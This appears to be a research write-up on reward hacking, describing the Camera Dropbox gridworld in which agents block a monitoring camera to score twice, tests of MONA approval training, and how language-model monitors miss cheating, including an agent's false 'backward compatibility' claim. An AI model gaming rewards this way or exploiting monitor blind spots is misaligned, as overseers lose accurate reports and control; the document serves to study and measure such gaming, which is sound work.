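The closest experiment with learned approval uses Camera Dropbox, a gridworld in which Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, their method of short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. An agent on a four-by-four grid with two boxes has 50 steps to push one into a hole in one corner. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and collect the reward twice.

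The measured reward is +1 for each box, while the intended reward is +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Both include a penalty of 0.01 per step. Blocking the camera therefore earns a measured reward of nearly 2 but a negative intended reward. To give exact approval, the researchers computed the best policy for the intended reward and used its estimate of future value to rate each action.

They then trained neural networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged the results of ten runs per method. Ordinary training led the agent to block the camera, and MONA led it to push in a single box. In a further experiment, MONA training removed camera blocking from a policy that always did it at the start. This shows that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering that it can block the camera.

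Heath replaced exact approval with two simple statistical models, logistic classifiers trained on sampled situations and actions. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and approval was the first minus the second. Heath varied the amount of training data, the calibration method, the length of training and whether the agent optimized over one step or four. The best calibrated run used 512 examples, a standard sigmoid-based calibration method and a one-step horizon. The table compares it with the reference runs released with the original study.

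| Training | Gaming | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1,000,000 |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval did neither in 88% of episodes. Its average true return was −0.363, which is consistent with usually running out of time, since 50 steps carry a penalty of 0.5 points. It also trained for the equivalent of only roughly 31 full-length episodes, about 650 times less than the reference agents. Heath ran most settings only once.

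Heath attributes the result to too little optimization rather than successful oversight, noting that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack." Longer training might produce either competent behaviour or renewed hacking. Heath also thinks the classifiers may have been too noisy to teach the agent anything. An earlier test by Farquhar and colleagues makes this plausible. When they removed the approval signal, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but they avoided gaming better than agents with very noisy approval.

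Two further runs would help interpret Heath's result of zero. Training with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same 1,536 steps would show whether any agent can learn to block the camera that quickly. Starting from a policy that already blocks the camera would show whether learned approval can remove that behavior, as exact approval did.

Training Heath's agents better would not settle the main question, because they could not ask or defer. The gaming that Heath measured also takes several steps, so even a reliable finding of no gaming would be little evidence about whether agents take single actions that the classifiers overrate.

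The gridworld would suit a small pilot study of that question because exact approval is available for every action. A researcher could keep the one-step horizon, train several sets of classifiers on different samples, and compare how often each of the five agents takes an action with a high classifier rating but low exact approval. However, with so few possible actions per step, the search would be much weaker than one over 1,000 patches.

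### Results that would mislead

A low gaming rate is weak evidence that uncertainty reduces gaming if the score maximizer hardly games either. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no reward hacking in any of six conditions, and suggests that its four-billion-parameter model may have been too weak to find such strategies. Gomez avoided this problem by leaving out six models that hacked in less than 8% of baseline attempts. A designer who screens agents this way should measure the baseline again afterwards, because agents picked for a high rate will tend to have a lower one when retested.

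If the gold rating comes from a learned model, it may share the approval models' errors, and the test would then count successful gaming as good work. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on attempts that were all known to contain cheating. The monitors caught 86–89% of it on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger repair tasks. One monitor accepted an agent's claim that its code preserved "backward compatibility", although the code contradicted the task. If the gold model were no more accurate than these monitors, an agent could appear to stop gaming when it had only switched to patches whose cheating the model misses.

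Gomez took more care with the solve rates. One of the evaluated models wrote the programs that checked the solutions, so Gomez had an unrelated model derive the rules separately. He found no genuine disagreement in 424 disputed attempts. Two models can still make the same mistake, but this is less likely when they work from an explicit rule for a mathematical problem than when they judge overall quality.

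The test would also overstate the benefit of asking if queries always got perfect answers. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) gave a learning agent advice about 20% of the possible situations and varied how uncertain the adviser was. The agent's total reward was 9,915 with fully certain advice, 5,216 at an uncertainty of 0.4 and 524 at 0.8. With no advice it was 698, so the most uncertain advice was worse than none. The test should therefore use real reviewers or simulate them with error rates measured on real ones. If the reviewers who answer queries also provide the gold ratings, the agents that ask will base their choices partly on the same judgments used to score them.

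Differences in the wording of agents' instructions can outweigh the effect under study. On one set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the instructions, without significantly changing its performance on the original tasks. If the agents are language models, they should all receive the same instructions, including any mention of reviewers, and the designer should choose the penalty and the number of reviews using separate tasks.

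The same number of reviews may also differ in cost. Xu and colleagues' judge took longer on uncertain cases than on random ones, and people may too. If reviews chosen for uncertainty take twice as long, the same money would buy twice as many reviews under ask-at-random. The designer should record reviewers' hours and repeat the comparison with equal time.
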